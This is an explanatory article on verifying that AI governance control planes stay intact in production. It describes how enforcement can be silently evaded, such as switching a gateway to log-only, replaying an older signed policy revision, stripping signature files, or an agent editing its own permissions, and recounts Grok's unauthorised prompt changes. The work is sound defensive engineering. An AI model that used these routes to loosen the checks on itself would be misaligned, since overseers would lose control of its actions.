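# Verifying that AI governance software and its policies are unaltered in production

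## What is an AI control plane, and what would it mean for one to be intact?

An AI control plane is the software that sets and enforces rules on what AI models and agents may do. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as querying a database or paying an invoice, and calls tools to carry them out. A typical control plane has a gateway that carries the agent's traffic, a policy engine that checks each request against written rules, and a management service where administrators edit and distribute those rules.

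Such software has become common quite quickly. In the view the research firm Forrester set out in December 2025, governance has to sit outside both the environments where companies build agents and those that orchestrate them (Forrester, *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack*). The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) made its version generally available on March 3, 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026), and Microsoft's followed in November (InfoQ, *Azure AI Gateway Reaches General Availability as a Standalone Service*, 2026). The payments company PayPal built its own. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business applications were using it by September 2026.

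They also concede that a central gateway concentrates risk, since it obtains credentials for every model provider, which makes it an attractive target. Designs for these systems tend to assume that the control plane itself is sound. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) explicitly treats the deciding component as trusted, and leaves both its compromise and the integrity of the machines beneath it out of scope. Verifying a control plane means looking for evidence to support that assumption.

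### One payment, from proposal to decision

In a hypothetical example, a company lets an agent pay supplier invoices. The company runs a gateway, which it ships as a container image (a package holding a program and everything it needs to run). A configuration file sets the gateway's mode to "enforce". Policy revision 42 is in force and requires human approval for payments above $500. An invoice for $740 arrives.

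The model selects the payment tool and fills in the payee and the amount. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) trace a similar action, an agent's email to a business partner, through their own system. They point out that no policy writer could have listed that action with those parameters beforehand, so the check has to happen when the agent makes the request.

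The request then reaches the enforcement point, a component that every request must pass through and that allows, refuses or alters it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) distinguishes voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the policy engine and could skip the call, from enforced compliance, where no action executes without passing through the engine. It argues that only enforced compliance gives verifiable guarantees. The design in *aiAuthZ* (2026) also keeps the rules and keys on a different host from the agent, so that a hijacked agent cannot rewrite its own permissions.

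Next, the gateway identifies the requester. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the agent's connection carries a credential that expires within minutes, and the mediator ignores any name the agent gives for itself. The policy engine then applies its rules to that identity, the action and the action's details. Engines differ in their defaults. AWS's engine denies any action that no policy permits, and a single policy that forbids an action overrides any that permit it.

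The control plane would allow payment of an 80-dollar invoice but refer a 740-dollar one to a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats such review as a third outcome, suited to actions that are lawful but consequential. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), approval lets the action continue, rejection ends it, and if nobody answers in time, the system ends or holds it, depending on how the organisation has configured it. The control plane logs the decision whatever the outcome.

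Someone could get that 740-dollar payment through without anyone being asked to approve it by replacing the gateway with a build that never calls the policy engine, changing one word in the configuration file, or adding a zero to the 500.

### Three kinds of artefact

An artefact is any file or package that an organisation releases and deploys. A control plane has three kinds of artefact worth checking separately, because they reach production by different routes and different people can change them.

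Binaries, including container images, are the programs themselves. Engineers change the source code, a build system turns it into an image, and a deployment pipeline replaces the running copies. This might happen a few times a month. The people who can alter the result are those who can merge code and those who administer the build system, the image store or the servers.

Configuration determines how the program behaves, including which policy engine it calls, what it does if the engine is down, and whether decisions are binding. It seldom changes, but a change can take seconds and needs no new build. In AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, a single required field accepts either ENFORCE or LOG_ONLY. Under LOG_ONLY, the engine evaluates every tool call and records what it would have decided, but blocks nothing. Each policy has a similar switch. PayPal's pilots of new rules can likewise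 be off, in "shadow" (evaluate and log only) or authoritative. Teams use these switches to try a rule on real traffic before it blocks anyone, but an administrator of the gateway can also use them to stop enforcement of every rule without removing any.

The policy set is the machine-readable rules plus the data they consult, and it is the part of the control plane that changes fastest. Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source policy engine, downloads policy sets as archives called bundles. With the sample settings in Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, it checks for a new bundle every 10 to 20 seconds. It enforces a new bundle immediately, without a restart. The people who write policy are often not engineers. AWS advertises that security and compliance teams can change the rules without touching the agent's code. At PayPal, as Sasidharan and colleagues describe it, administrators of a business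 unit propose spending caps for their own unit. Some caps take effect automatically where the platform allows it. The rest need approval from a platform administrator, and nobody may approve their own request. However, a unit's administrator can switch off a model for the unit without approval.

A policy set contains data as well as rules, and the data is easy to overlook. PayPal's rules name organisational leaders, and the gateway looks up each caller's reporting chain in the staff directory. A reorganisation therefore changes a team's access and budgets even though nobody has edited a rule. Likewise, adding a name to the invented company's list of people entitled to approve large payments changes what revision 42 allows.

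### The terms

A digest is a short value computed from a file's contents; if the contents change, so does the digest. A signature is a value made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to check that the private key's holder endorsed a given digest.

A build attestation is a signed statement about how an artefact was produced or tested before deployment. The most common kind is provenance, a record of the source and build process from which the artefact was made. Much of this vocabulary comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software between its source code and its users. SLSA's *Software attestations* explains that a plain signature conveys one bit, and that the signer and checker have to agree beforehand on what it means, such as "we made this" or "this passed testing". An attestation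 contains an explicit statement of the meaning, and its signature shows only who made that statement.

A measurement is a digest of a component, taken as a machine loads it and stored where later software cannot overwrite it. Remote attestation is a signed report from a machine's hardware or firmware about what software was loaded on it. A reference value is the approved digest or measurement that a checker compares with the observed one. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, notes that others call these "golden measurements" and that the comparison need not be a test of equality, so a checker could require "revision 42 or later".

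"Attestation" thus has two senses, and SLSA's definition includes a warning not to confuse them. A build attestation describes a file, regardless of where or whether that file runs. Remote attestation describes one machine at one time and doesn't show who reviewed the code. Some uses are looser still. Oswal and Cadeddu apply the word to a signed log of agents' decisions, and the blog post *two kinds of attestation* (2026) discusses a planned programme under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act in which it might mean filling out a form about security practices. When a vendor calls a gateway "attested", it is worth asking which meaning the vendor intends.

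### Four claims that people confuse

Suppose an auditor asks the invented company whether its payment controls are intact, and an engineer says yes. The engineer could mean any of four things.

The weakest sense of "intact" is that the artefact is unaltered. For example, if the bundle holding revision 42 has the same digest as last week, nobody has edited it since. The matching digest doesn't show where the bundle came from or whether it was already malicious last week.

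A signature or provenance record supports a different claim, that the artefact came from the approved source, meaning the company's own build system made it from the company's own repository. Suppose revision 41, from before the finance team tightened the rules, had set the limit at 5,000 dollars. That revision is also unaltered and came from the approved source, so neither claim rules out a rollback attack, in which someone replaces a current artefact with an older one whose signature is still valid.

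So somebody has to show, with evidence from production, that revision 42 is the version now running. The running version can differ from the approved one even without an attacker. PayPal's management interface reports the "saved" revision and the "enforced" revision separately, because administrators need to see when a change has gone live. If a gateway there fails to load a new bundle, it keeps the last good one. Open Policy Agent does the same when a bundle's signature does not verify. This is sensible, since the alternative is an outage or no rules at all, but the company's console could then show 42 while 41 governs the payments. Any difference between the approved state and the running state, malicious or accidental, is called drift.

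An intact control plane can still enforce bad rules. Revision 42, as described, would allow two 400-dollar payments towards a single 800-dollar invoice, and every digest and signature would still match. SLSA likewise does not cover code quality or malicious producers.

### What the approver would record

At the moment of approval, someone at the company should write down what "approved" consists of. For this gateway a reasonable record would hold:

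- the digest of the gateway image, with the source revision and the build system that its provenance ought to name
- the digest of the configuration file and, as a separate entry, the value "enforce" for the mode
- the digest of the policy bundle, and its label, 42
- the digest of the approver list, if the company keeps it outside the bundle
- the public keys that count for checking signatures
- the measurements to expect from the machine at start, where the hardware can report them.

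The mode has its own entry because in some products an administrator can change it through a management interface, after which the file on disk no longer reliably shows what the gateway does. The digest is needed in addition to the label 42 because, in Open Policy Agent, whoever builds a bundle supplies its revision label, so two different bundles could have the same one.

The same technique works for agents. Kaptein and colleagues propose storing a digest of each agent's definition when the organisation registers the agent, and recomputing the digest at the start of every task to catch an agent that has modified itself.

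### Where each artefact can change

Between the approval and an ordinary afternoon in production lie several handovers, and each artefact is exposed at every one.

| Stage | Gateway image | Configuration file | Policy revision 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A late commit slips in after review | Someone edits the file after sign-off | Someone edits a rule between review and approval |
| Build | A compromised build server inserts code | A template fills in test settings | The packaging step picks up an old rule file |
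| Release | An attacker uploads a substitute image | Someone overwrites the stored copy | The bundle server offers revision 41 |
| Deployment | A reusable name now points to another image | An operator overrides the mode to ease a rollout | The gateway has the wrong bundle address |
| Start | Altered system software tampers with the program | A local setting takes precedence over the file | The engine loads an old bundle saved on disk |
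| Hours of running | An intruder modifies the program in memory | An administrator switches to log-only | The engine fetches revision 43 |

SLSA lists well-known precedents for several of these. Attackers broke into the PHP project's source server and added two malicious commits. At SolarWinds, attackers planted a tool on the build platform that inserted malicious behaviour during each build. At Codecov, attackers used leaked credentials to put a malicious file in the storage bucket that users downloaded from directly.

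Defences also apply at particular stages. At release, a transparency log, which is a public append-only record, makes secretly issued or rewritten entries detectable. At deployment, admission control blocks software from starting if it does not meet stated conditions. At start and afterwards, a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a machine, can protect running code and report measurements of it. For policy changes, PayPal can bind an approval to the exact differences the reviewer saw, so that later edits can be detected.

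The bottom row of the table is the hardest to cover. The last threat on SLSA's list is how people use the software once they have it, which the specification does not address. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that an organisation makes a trust decision once, at deployment, and relies on it for every later request, even though a dependency may have since updated or a model's address may lead somewhere new. They also report that a component meant to verify records in their own control plane verified nothing for fifty days, while its status showed as ready the whole time. Its health signal depended on the absence of errors, and a disconnected verifier produces no errors.

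## Why does a correct deployment not show that the controls are in force?

Suppose the auditor returns to the invented company and asks whether revision 42 is governing payments this afternoon. An engineer opens Monday's deployment log, which lists the approved digests and ends with "success". Nobody has reported a change since then, so the engineer concludes that the controls are in force.

That is a reasonable guess, and on most afternoons it would probably be right. But the conclusion follows only if four further things are true:

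- Monday's deployment reached every running copy of the gateway.
- Each copy is using what it received, rather than an override or an older version.
- Nothing except another deployment can change what the gateway does.
- If any of this had gone wrong, somebody would have noticed and told the engineer.

All four have failed in production systems, and the operators or regulators later published what happened. Some of these systems were not AI control planes, but they too had a program, its settings, and data that the program reads while it runs.

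### One server out of eight

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. In 2012 it added a feature to the system that routed its orders to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the release in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Starting on July 27, Knight copied the new code onto its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one server. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

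The old code on the eighth server contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the flag (an on-off marker) that had once activated Power Peg. When orders carrying the flag arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested the function afterwards. The server therefore kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. In 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

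The flag was correct, but the wrong program read it, so checking only the settings would have found nothing. Inspecting one server at random would probably have missed the problem too, because seven times out of eight that server would have had the right code.

While searching for the fault in the live system, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers began running Power Peg too. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the deployment could have caught the missed server.

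The SEC also objected to a certificate that Knight's chief executive had signed that March. The rules required the chief executive to certify that the firm's controls complied with them, but the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, but held that the two statements were not equivalent. Similarly, the engineer's deployment log is good evidence that the company followed a process, but it does not show that the controls are in force.

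### Changes that need no release

A gateway's behaviour can change without a new deployment, through the policy engine's own downloads, the administrator's management interface or feature flags. Companies use feature flags to switch part of a program on for chosen users or regions without a new release. An agent with write access to its own settings can also loosen the rules that are supposed to restrict it.

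Environment variables are easier to miss. A program receives these values from its surroundings when it starts, and they often override what its files contain. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests to many companies' models, downloads a list of models and their prices called the cost map. According to its documentation, one environment variable makes the gateway fetch the map from a different address, and another makes it use the copy included in its release. Someone who checked only the gateway's image would not see either variable.

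A variable can also stop working even though its value hasn't changed. In January 2026 a LiteLLM developer accidentally removed the code that applied one such variable to the gateway's administration pages, and LiteLLM took about four days to merge a fix. Users noticed because the pages stopped loading. If the variable had switched on a safety check instead, the pages would have loaded normally and users would not have had that sign of the failure.

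The owner of a version tag such as "stable" can also point it at a new image at any time, so two servers that both run the "stable" gateway may be running different builds, depending on when each last started. LiteLLM's default address for the cost map similarly leads to whatever is currently on the main branch of the project's code.

The best-known unauthorised change of this kind affected Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Grok's behaviour depends partly on a system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI gives the model along with each user's message. A system prompt is a weaker control than a policy engine because the model may not follow it, but like a policy engine's rules, it is a short text that someone can change in seconds.

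On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot that answers users on X. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, the unauthorised change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Cheddar reported that Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or video games. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one bypassed it.

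Users noticed that afternoon, and by the next morning Grok's answers had changed, according to a CNBC story carried by NBC DFW (*Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'*, 2025). The altered prompt was probably live for between half a day and a little over a day. xAI gave an explanation on Thursday night but did not say who had changed the prompt or how the change had avoided review. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

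It was the second such episode in three months. In February, an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports co-founder Igor Babuschkin's explanation that the employee thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it. Users, who could read Grok's prompt, found the instruction, and xAI removed it. Babuschkin took this as a sign that the system was working. The change was detected, but only because outsiders happened to look, and nothing had stopped the employee from making it.

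Then an update that xAI made itself caused a worse failure. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a change to code that fed into the bot brought discarded instructions back into use, and Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI noticed the bad responses the next morning, and the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). xAI had to run experiments on the instructions to find out which ones were responsible.

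By then xAI was publishing its prompts. But the software developer Simon Willison wrote that one of the sentences xAI blamed did not appear in the history of the published prompts, and he recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when deploying it. A public copy that people update by hand is another record of what they meant to run, which may differ from what is running.

### Policy data that spread in seconds

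Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025 began in Service Control, an enforcement point that checks requests to Google's cloud services against quotas and other policies. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's full account of the failure.

On May 29, Google had released a version of Service Control with additional quota checks. It rolled out the new version region by region and saw no problem, because the faulty code would run only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did during the rollout. Google believes a feature flag would have exposed the fault in testing, but it had not put the new feature behind one.

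Two weeks later, a policy change containing blank fields entered the database. Google's preliminary analysis, preserved in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), attributed the change to an invalid automated quota update. Google copies this data around the world within seconds because customers' quotas apply globally. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, ran the untested code and crashed, then restarted and crashed again.

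Engineers began investigating within two minutes, found the cause within ten, and had switched off the faulty path everywhere within 40. In one large region, the restarting programs then overloaded the database they all depended on, and the main incident lasted three hours.

The program that crashed was the same one that had been running just before the outage, with the same digest. Google had rolled it out cautiously over days, which provided good evidence about the old parts of the program but almost none about the new part. The policy data, which could change the program's behaviour just as much, had no comparable rollout. Google has since promised to roll out such data gradually, with enough time to detect problems.

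Google also promised that Service Control would "fail open", meaning that when a check breaks, requests go through without it. This seems sensible for quotas, since a few customers exceeding their limits does less harm than a worldwide outage. But an AI control plane that failed open would let the 740-dollar invoice through without anyone's approval. Failing open would also prevent the kind of crash that made Google's fault impossible to miss, so a similar fault could go unnoticed.

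A later incident at Google involved a control on AI models. On February 27, 2026, a configuration change to the safety filtering service behind all Gemini models triggered a fault that reduced the filter's capacity. Customers received overload errors for nearly two hours (Google Cloud, 2026). An automated alert reached engineers 17 minutes after the errors began, and they restored the previous configuration.

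### An old copy and a stale memory

LiteLLM's two incidents in early 2026 were much smaller, but they show how a gateway can receive an update and still not use it.

On January 27, LiteLLM merged a contributor's change that added an extra bracket to its cost map. Gateways that fetched the file could not read it, so they fell back to the copy packaged with their own release, without logging a warning. Older releases contained older copies, which lacked the newest models. The gateways still passed requests for those models but recorded their cost as zero (LiteLLM, *Incident Report*, 2026). A spending cap that relied on those figures would presumably have treated the calls as free.

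Users complained that the gateway didn't recognise newer models, and the maintainers reversed the change after about 20 minutes. The effect may have lasted longer, because LiteLLM reads the map file when it starts. A gateway that started during those 20 minutes could have kept the old copy until its next reload or restart. The project has since added an automatic check of the file and a warning when a gateway falls back to the old copy.

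The fallback kept requests flowing, as its designers intended, but operators had no way to tell whether a gateway was using current or old data. Open Policy Agent's practice of keeping the last good bundle, described earlier, carries the same risk if nobody reads the error it reports.

In the February incident, the gateway received and loaded the correct file but still enforced an access rule incorrectly. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes the rule, which let certain users call any model made by Anthropic. When a new Anthropic model came out, an administrator told the running gateway to reload the cost map. The gateway did so, but the access rule used a separate list of Anthropic's models, which the program had built in memory at startup and never rebuilt. The gateway therefore refused every request for the new model from those users.

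The administrator reloaded the map again, with the same result. Finding the cause and deploying a fix took about three hours. Anyone comparing the downloaded map with the approved one during that time would have found that they matched.

The stale memory made this gateway too strict, so users complained, but the same kind of fault could make a gateway too lenient. If the invented company removed someone from its list of approvers and the gateway kept using a list it had built that morning, the removed person could still approve payments all afternoon.

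### When nobody reports a change

The engineer's argument relies heavily on nobody having reported a problem. In these cases, how quickly anyone noticed a failure depended mostly on how much it inconvenienced people. Google's engineers responded to a worldwide crash within two minutes. Grok's odd answers in May 2025 didn't attract attention until the afternoon, even though they appeared on a public network with a huge audience.

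A control that has stopped blocking actions inconveniences almost nobody. The agent completes its task, the supplier gets paid, and the company might discover the missing approval only when someone reviews the accounts. Published incidents are therefore a skewed sample, made up mostly of failures that people noticed, because less noticeable failures are less likely to be reported.

Warnings can go unread, or a failure can disable the system that sends them. On the morning of Knight's losses, its systems sent staff 97 emails before the market opened, each naming the order router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Google's public status page ran on the infrastructure that had failed, so Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers' own monitoring also ran on Google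 Cloud, so it did not alert them to the outage.

### Intent, and what signatures would have caught

Signatures might not have shown that the controls were in force, even if each of these organisations had signed every program, prompt, configuration file and policy update and had checked the signature whenever a system loaded one.

| Case | Intent | Would every signature have stayed valid? |
|---|---|---|
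| Knight's missed server, 2012 | Accidental | Yes. The eighth server had a genuine old release. |
| Grok prompt, February 2025 | Unauthorised but well meant | Only if an employee could get a change signed without a reviewer. |
| Grok prompt, May 2025 | Unauthorised, motive unknown | Only if the person who avoided review could also get a signature. |
| Google Cloud policy data, June 2025 | Accidental | Yes. Google's own systems issued the update. |
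| Grok's discarded instructions, July 2025 | Accidental | Yes. xAI made the update itself. |
| LiteLLM cost map, January 2026 | Accidental | Yes. The old copy came inside a genuine release. |
| LiteLLM reload, February 2026 | Accidental | Yes. The stale list existed only in memory. |
| Gemini safety filter, February 2026 | Accidental | Yes. Google made the change. |

Signatures could have helped only with the two unauthorised prompt changes, and only if a reviewer, rather than an automatic pipeline, controlled the signing key. In the accidental cases, the organisation would have signed the mistake.

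None of the eight cases in the table is a confirmed attack. This doesn't show that attacks are rare, because companies may be more willing to publish an account of an honest mistake than of a break-in. A malicious release can also have a valid signature. In October 2026, LiteLLM's own release pipeline built and signed a malicious version.

Intent matters much less for deciding whether a control is in force than for deciding what to do about an employee. If a gateway's mode is "log only", the payments go through whether an attacker changed it, an administrator changed it to help a colleague, or a template filled in the wrong value. Investigators often can't tell at first what the intent was, if any, and the public still can't tell for the change to Grok's prompt in May 2025.

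### Would immutable infrastructure remove the problem?

Many engineers would object that these failures come from letting people change running systems. With immutable infrastructure, a company never changes a running server. It builds a new image, starts new servers from it and shuts the old ones down. If the company follows this strictly, the deployment record describes everything that can affect the gateway, and the engineer's argument becomes much stronger.

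The approach would have helped in several of these cases. Knight would not have copied files onto servers that still held a function abandoned nine years earlier, although any server missed during the replacement would still have run the old image. LiteLLM's February fault arose only because the gateway reloaded its data without restarting. A fresh copy of the gateway would have built its list of models from the current map.

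Immutability is much harder to apply to policy data than to software. Suppose a person who can approve payments leaves a company at noon. If the approver list is part of the gateway's image, the company has to build, test and roll out a new image to remove that person's power to approve, and some gateways will have the old list until the rollout finishes. If the company instead keeps the list outside the image so that it can be changed at once, the control can change even though the image is immutable. PayPal's gateway looks up each caller's managers in the staff directory, so it could not work from a frozen copy for long.

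LiteLLM lets operators make the cost map immutable by setting the gateway to use only the copy in its release instead of downloading newer ones. This protects the gateway from a malformed file on the project's main branch, but until the operator upgrades, the map has no entries for models released after that version of the gateway. The January incident put gateways into the same state by accident.

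Google's outage is the hardest case for the immutable view. The program that crashed had not changed for two weeks, so freezing it would not have prevented the outage. The change was in quota data, which Google needs to keep consistent worldwide almost instantly. Google's engineers also ended the outage by switching off the faulty check in the running system. After recovering, Google froze all changes to Service Control and all manual policy pushes, but only until it had repaired the system.

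A sensible compromise is to make as much of the system as possible unchangeable after deployment. The invented company could build the gateway's program and its "enforce" setting into an image, and disable any interface that changes the mode. The engineer's log would then be decent evidence of both, provided someone had counted the servers. The approver list and the policy bundle could still change after deployment, so the engineer would need evidence from the running gateways showing which version of each they hold and how old it is.

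LiteLLM now provides something like this for its cost map. An operator can check where a running gateway got its map, whether an environment variable is forcing that choice, why the gateway fell back if it did, and how many models the map contains. These checks would have revealed the stale copy in January, but they would have shown nothing wrong in February, when the gateway had loaded the new map but its access rule still used the old list.

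## What does a signature on a binary, configuration file or policy set prove?

Signatures help detect whether someone altered or swapped a file on its way from the approver to the gateway. Knight's missed server, Google's blank policy fields and LiteLLM's old cost map were different problems, and all would have passed a signature check. How well signatures detect tampering depends on details that vary a good deal between products.

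### From approval to loading

Suppose the invented company wants its gateways to load policy revision 42 exactly as the finance team approved it. The work takes five steps:

1. Fix the exact bytes. The build system packs the rules and their data into one archive. After this, nobody may fill in a template or convert line endings, because either would change the digest.
2. Compute the digest. SHA-256, the usual function, turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal characters.
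3. Sign. A signing program uses the private key and the digest to make the signature.
4. Distribute. The company publishes the archive with its signature, and gives the gateways its public key by a separate route.
5. Verify before loading. The gateway recomputes the digest from the bytes it received, checks the signature with the public key, and loads those same bytes only if the check passes.

The gateway has to load the same bytes it checked, because if it reopens the file to load it, someone could swap the file in between. Microsoft's *ADR 0029* (2026), a proposed design for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, avoids this by keeping the checked contents in memory. The proposal also explains that, without signatures, the toolkit would load any valid policy file it found on disk, so anyone who could write to the right folder could change the rules for every agent.

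A published checksum, which is a digest posted next to the download, gives weaker protection than a signature. Kalu and Davis (2025) point out in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that a checksum has no connection to a publisher. Someone who replaces the archive on the server can replace the checksum too, but they would need the publisher's private key to make a new signature.

Kalu and Davis accept that a signature may be redundant when a customer downloads directly from a well-secured registry (a store of published packages). They still argue for signing because files rarely stay there. Companies copy them through mirrors, caches and removable disks, where the registry's access controls no longer apply and copies can go stale. Registries can also have security failures. Attackers broke into RubyGems.org, which distributes packages for the Ruby language, in 2013, and a bug found there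 in 2016 could have let someone replace certain packages after upload.

### Same settings, different digests

These are two versions of the gateway's configuration file:

```json
{"mode": "enforce", "if_engine_down": "deny"}
```

```json
{
  "if_engine_down": "deny",
  "mode": "enforce"
}
```

A gateway would read the same two settings from either file, but the bytes differ, so the digests differ and a signature on one file fails on the other. Even adding a line break after the closing brace of an empty configuration, `{}`, changes the start of its SHA-256 digest from 44136fa3 to ca3d163b. A text editor that tidies files when saving them could therefore set off a tampering alarm, and staff who see enough false alarms will stop believing them.

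The usual solution is a canonical form, an agreed way of writing data so that equivalent files produce identical bytes. For structured data in JSON or YAML, Open Policy Agent parses the file, sorts the fields of every object alphabetically and computes the digest from the result, so spacing and field order do not affect the digest. Open Policy Agent treats rule files as plain bytes, so editing even a comment changes the digest.

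With a canonical form, the gateway has to parse a file before it can check whether anyone has tampered with it, and its parser has to agree with the signer's. YAML parsers may disagree. Under YAML 1.1, `mode: off` sets the mode to the logical value "false", while under YAML 1.2 it sets it to the word "off". Microsoft therefore proposes to compute the digests of policy files from their raw bytes, and to use a canonical form only for the manifest, the signed list of files and their digests. That seems the better choice for a control plane, where an automated release process writes the files and has no reason to reformat them.

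A signature over several fields joined together may not prove where one field ends and the next begins. The open-source program agentkernel, which runs AI coding agents in isolated virtual machines, signs a version number, an optional expiry time and the policy text, joined without separators. An attacker could therefore move the expiry time out of its own field and into the start of the policy text, producing a bundle that never expires but whose signature still verifies. This probably gains the attacker nothing, because the stray date should stop the policy engine from reading the rules. Including each field's length in the signed data would remove the need to rely on that failure.

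### How Open Policy Agent checks a bundle

A signed Open Policy Agent bundle is an ordinary bundle with one extra file, `.signatures.json`. This file contains a signed list of the path and digest of every other file, including the manifest that holds the revision label.

When a new bundle arrives, the engine checks the signature on the list, using a key that the operator supplied separately. It then checks that the list and the archive contain exactly the same files, so an attacker can't add a rule. Finally, it recomputes every digest. If any check fails, the engine keeps its existing bundle and reports the failure in its status updates and error log. A gateway starting for the first time has no existing bundle, so what happens depends on how the gateway handles an engine that returns no decision.

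Whether any checking happens depends on the engine's settings as well as on the bundle:

| | Engine set to verify | Engine not set to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle has a signature file | Checks it, then accepts or rejects the bundle | Rejects the bundle |
| Bundle has no signature file | Rejects the bundle | Accepts the bundle unchecked |

The behavior in the top right cell catches a team that signs its bundles but forgets to turn on verification. It doesn't stop an attacker, who can delete the signature file, which puts the bundle in the cell below.

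Several details of Open Policy Agent could mislead an auditor. Its testing commands do not verify signatures, so a bundle that passes its tests may have an invalid signature. "Delta" bundles, which send small changes to data without resending the whole bundle, cannot carry signatures. A team might update a list of approvers this way, but if it wants every change to the list signed, it has to send whole bundles. Open Policy Agent also supports the old digest functions MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same digest. Someone who prepared such a pair could get the harmless file signed and ship the other.

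The sample signature in the documentation uses HS256, in which the same secret key makes and checks the signature. An intruder who took the key from any one gateway could therefore sign policies for all of them. The documentation's configuration example avoids this by using RS256, which has separate private and public keys.

### When unsigned files pass

agentkernel's check is designed to be stricter than Open Policy Agent's, but release 0.18.1 does not load the real keys it needs. The check requires a recognised key that is currently valid, a good signature, an expiry time that has not passed, and a version number no lower than a given minimum. The engine skips the whole check if the operator has listed no keys. If the operator has listed some, the code fills each one with 32 zero bytes as a placeholder, so a bundle signed with the company's actual key would fail. According to a comment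 in the code, a production system would load the real keys.

agentkernel also handles failure differently from Open Policy Agent. At startup, it reads the policy bundle it last saved to disk. If that copy fails the signature check or has passed its maximum age, the engine loads a built-in default that lets authenticated users perform any action on the virtual machines. Damaging one file could therefore remove the restrictions until the engine fetched a good bundle from its policy server. An auditor who asks only whether a product verifies signatures would miss this. If a bad bundle arrives later, while the engine is running, the current policy stays in place.

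NVIDIA's AICR, a tool that generates deployment bundles for AI computing clusters, doesn't sign bundles unless the user adds the option `--attest`. NVIDIA's *Artifact Verification* defines four levels of trust. The top level, "verified", requires a valid signature on the bundle, proof that NVIDIA's build system made the tool, and no outside data. "Attested" means the bundle's signature is valid but one of the other conditions isn't met. "Unverified" means the files match their checksums but are unsigned, and "unknown" means something is missing or wrong.

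By default, the tool works out the highest level that a bundle could reach and tests for that, so that deliberately unsigned bundles do not fail. This means that the strictness of the check depends partly on the bundle's own contents. Someone who altered a signed bundle could recompute the checksums and delete the signature files, and the result would look like a bundle that was never signed. Users who expect signatures can prevent this by setting the minimum level to "attested" or "verified".

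### What the signature leaves out

Even when the company signs its gateway image, its configuration file and its policy bundle, the gateway's behaviour depends on other inputs:

- Environment variables. The one that sets the address of LiteLLM's cost map is an example.
- Secrets. Nobody should put passwords and access keys in a bundle that many people can read, so the gateway receives them when it starts. With a test system's credentials, it might consult the test system's list of approvers.
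- Rules stored in a database. Where administrators edit rules in a web console, the rules are usually rows in a database, and a signature on the image doesn't cover them.
- Data fetched from elsewhere. PayPal's gateway consults the staff directory. Open Policy Agent can accept data through its programming interface alongside a bundle, if the bundle's manifest claims only part of the data for itself. By default a bundle claims everything, which rules this out.
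- Command-line options. For bundles loaded from disk, Open Policy Agent takes the verification key from an option in the command that starts it, so whoever writes that command chooses the key.

The signature usually doesn't cover the instruction to verify signatures either. In Microsoft's proposal, that instruction is in a file called `trust.yaml`, which lists the publishers and keys that an organisation accepts. The proposal relies on the operating system or the deployment process to protect this file, and has the loader log the file's digest at every start so that a change shows up in the log. NVIDIA's tool sensibly caps any bundle that uses external data at "attested", so the user at least learns that the bundle used something unsigned.

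### Revision 41 comes back

Revision 41, with its 5,000-dollar limit, still has a valid signature. An attacker who gains control of the server that distributes bundles, but doesn't have the private key, can't change any policy but could offer the gateways the old file. The engine would check the signature, compare the file lists and recompute the digests, and find that everything matches. Within seconds revision 41 would be in force, and the 740-dollar invoice would go through without a person seeing it. A mirror that had stopped updating could cause the same problem by accident.

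Open Policy Agent doesn't prevent this by itself. A signature can include the time of signing, but the engine ignores that field. The signature also covers the revision label, but the label is free text (the documentation's example is a hexadecimal string from a version-control system), so the engine can't determine which of two labels is newer. Revoking the signing key would invalidate revision 42 as well as revision 41.

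One remedy is to include a version counter in the signed content. The gateway stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. agentkernel does this for bundles it downloads, but not for the copy it loads from disk at startup. Its cache code also keeps the number in an ordinary unsigned file. Someone able to edit that file could lower the number to let an old policy in, or raise it so far that the engine rejects every genuine update as out of date.

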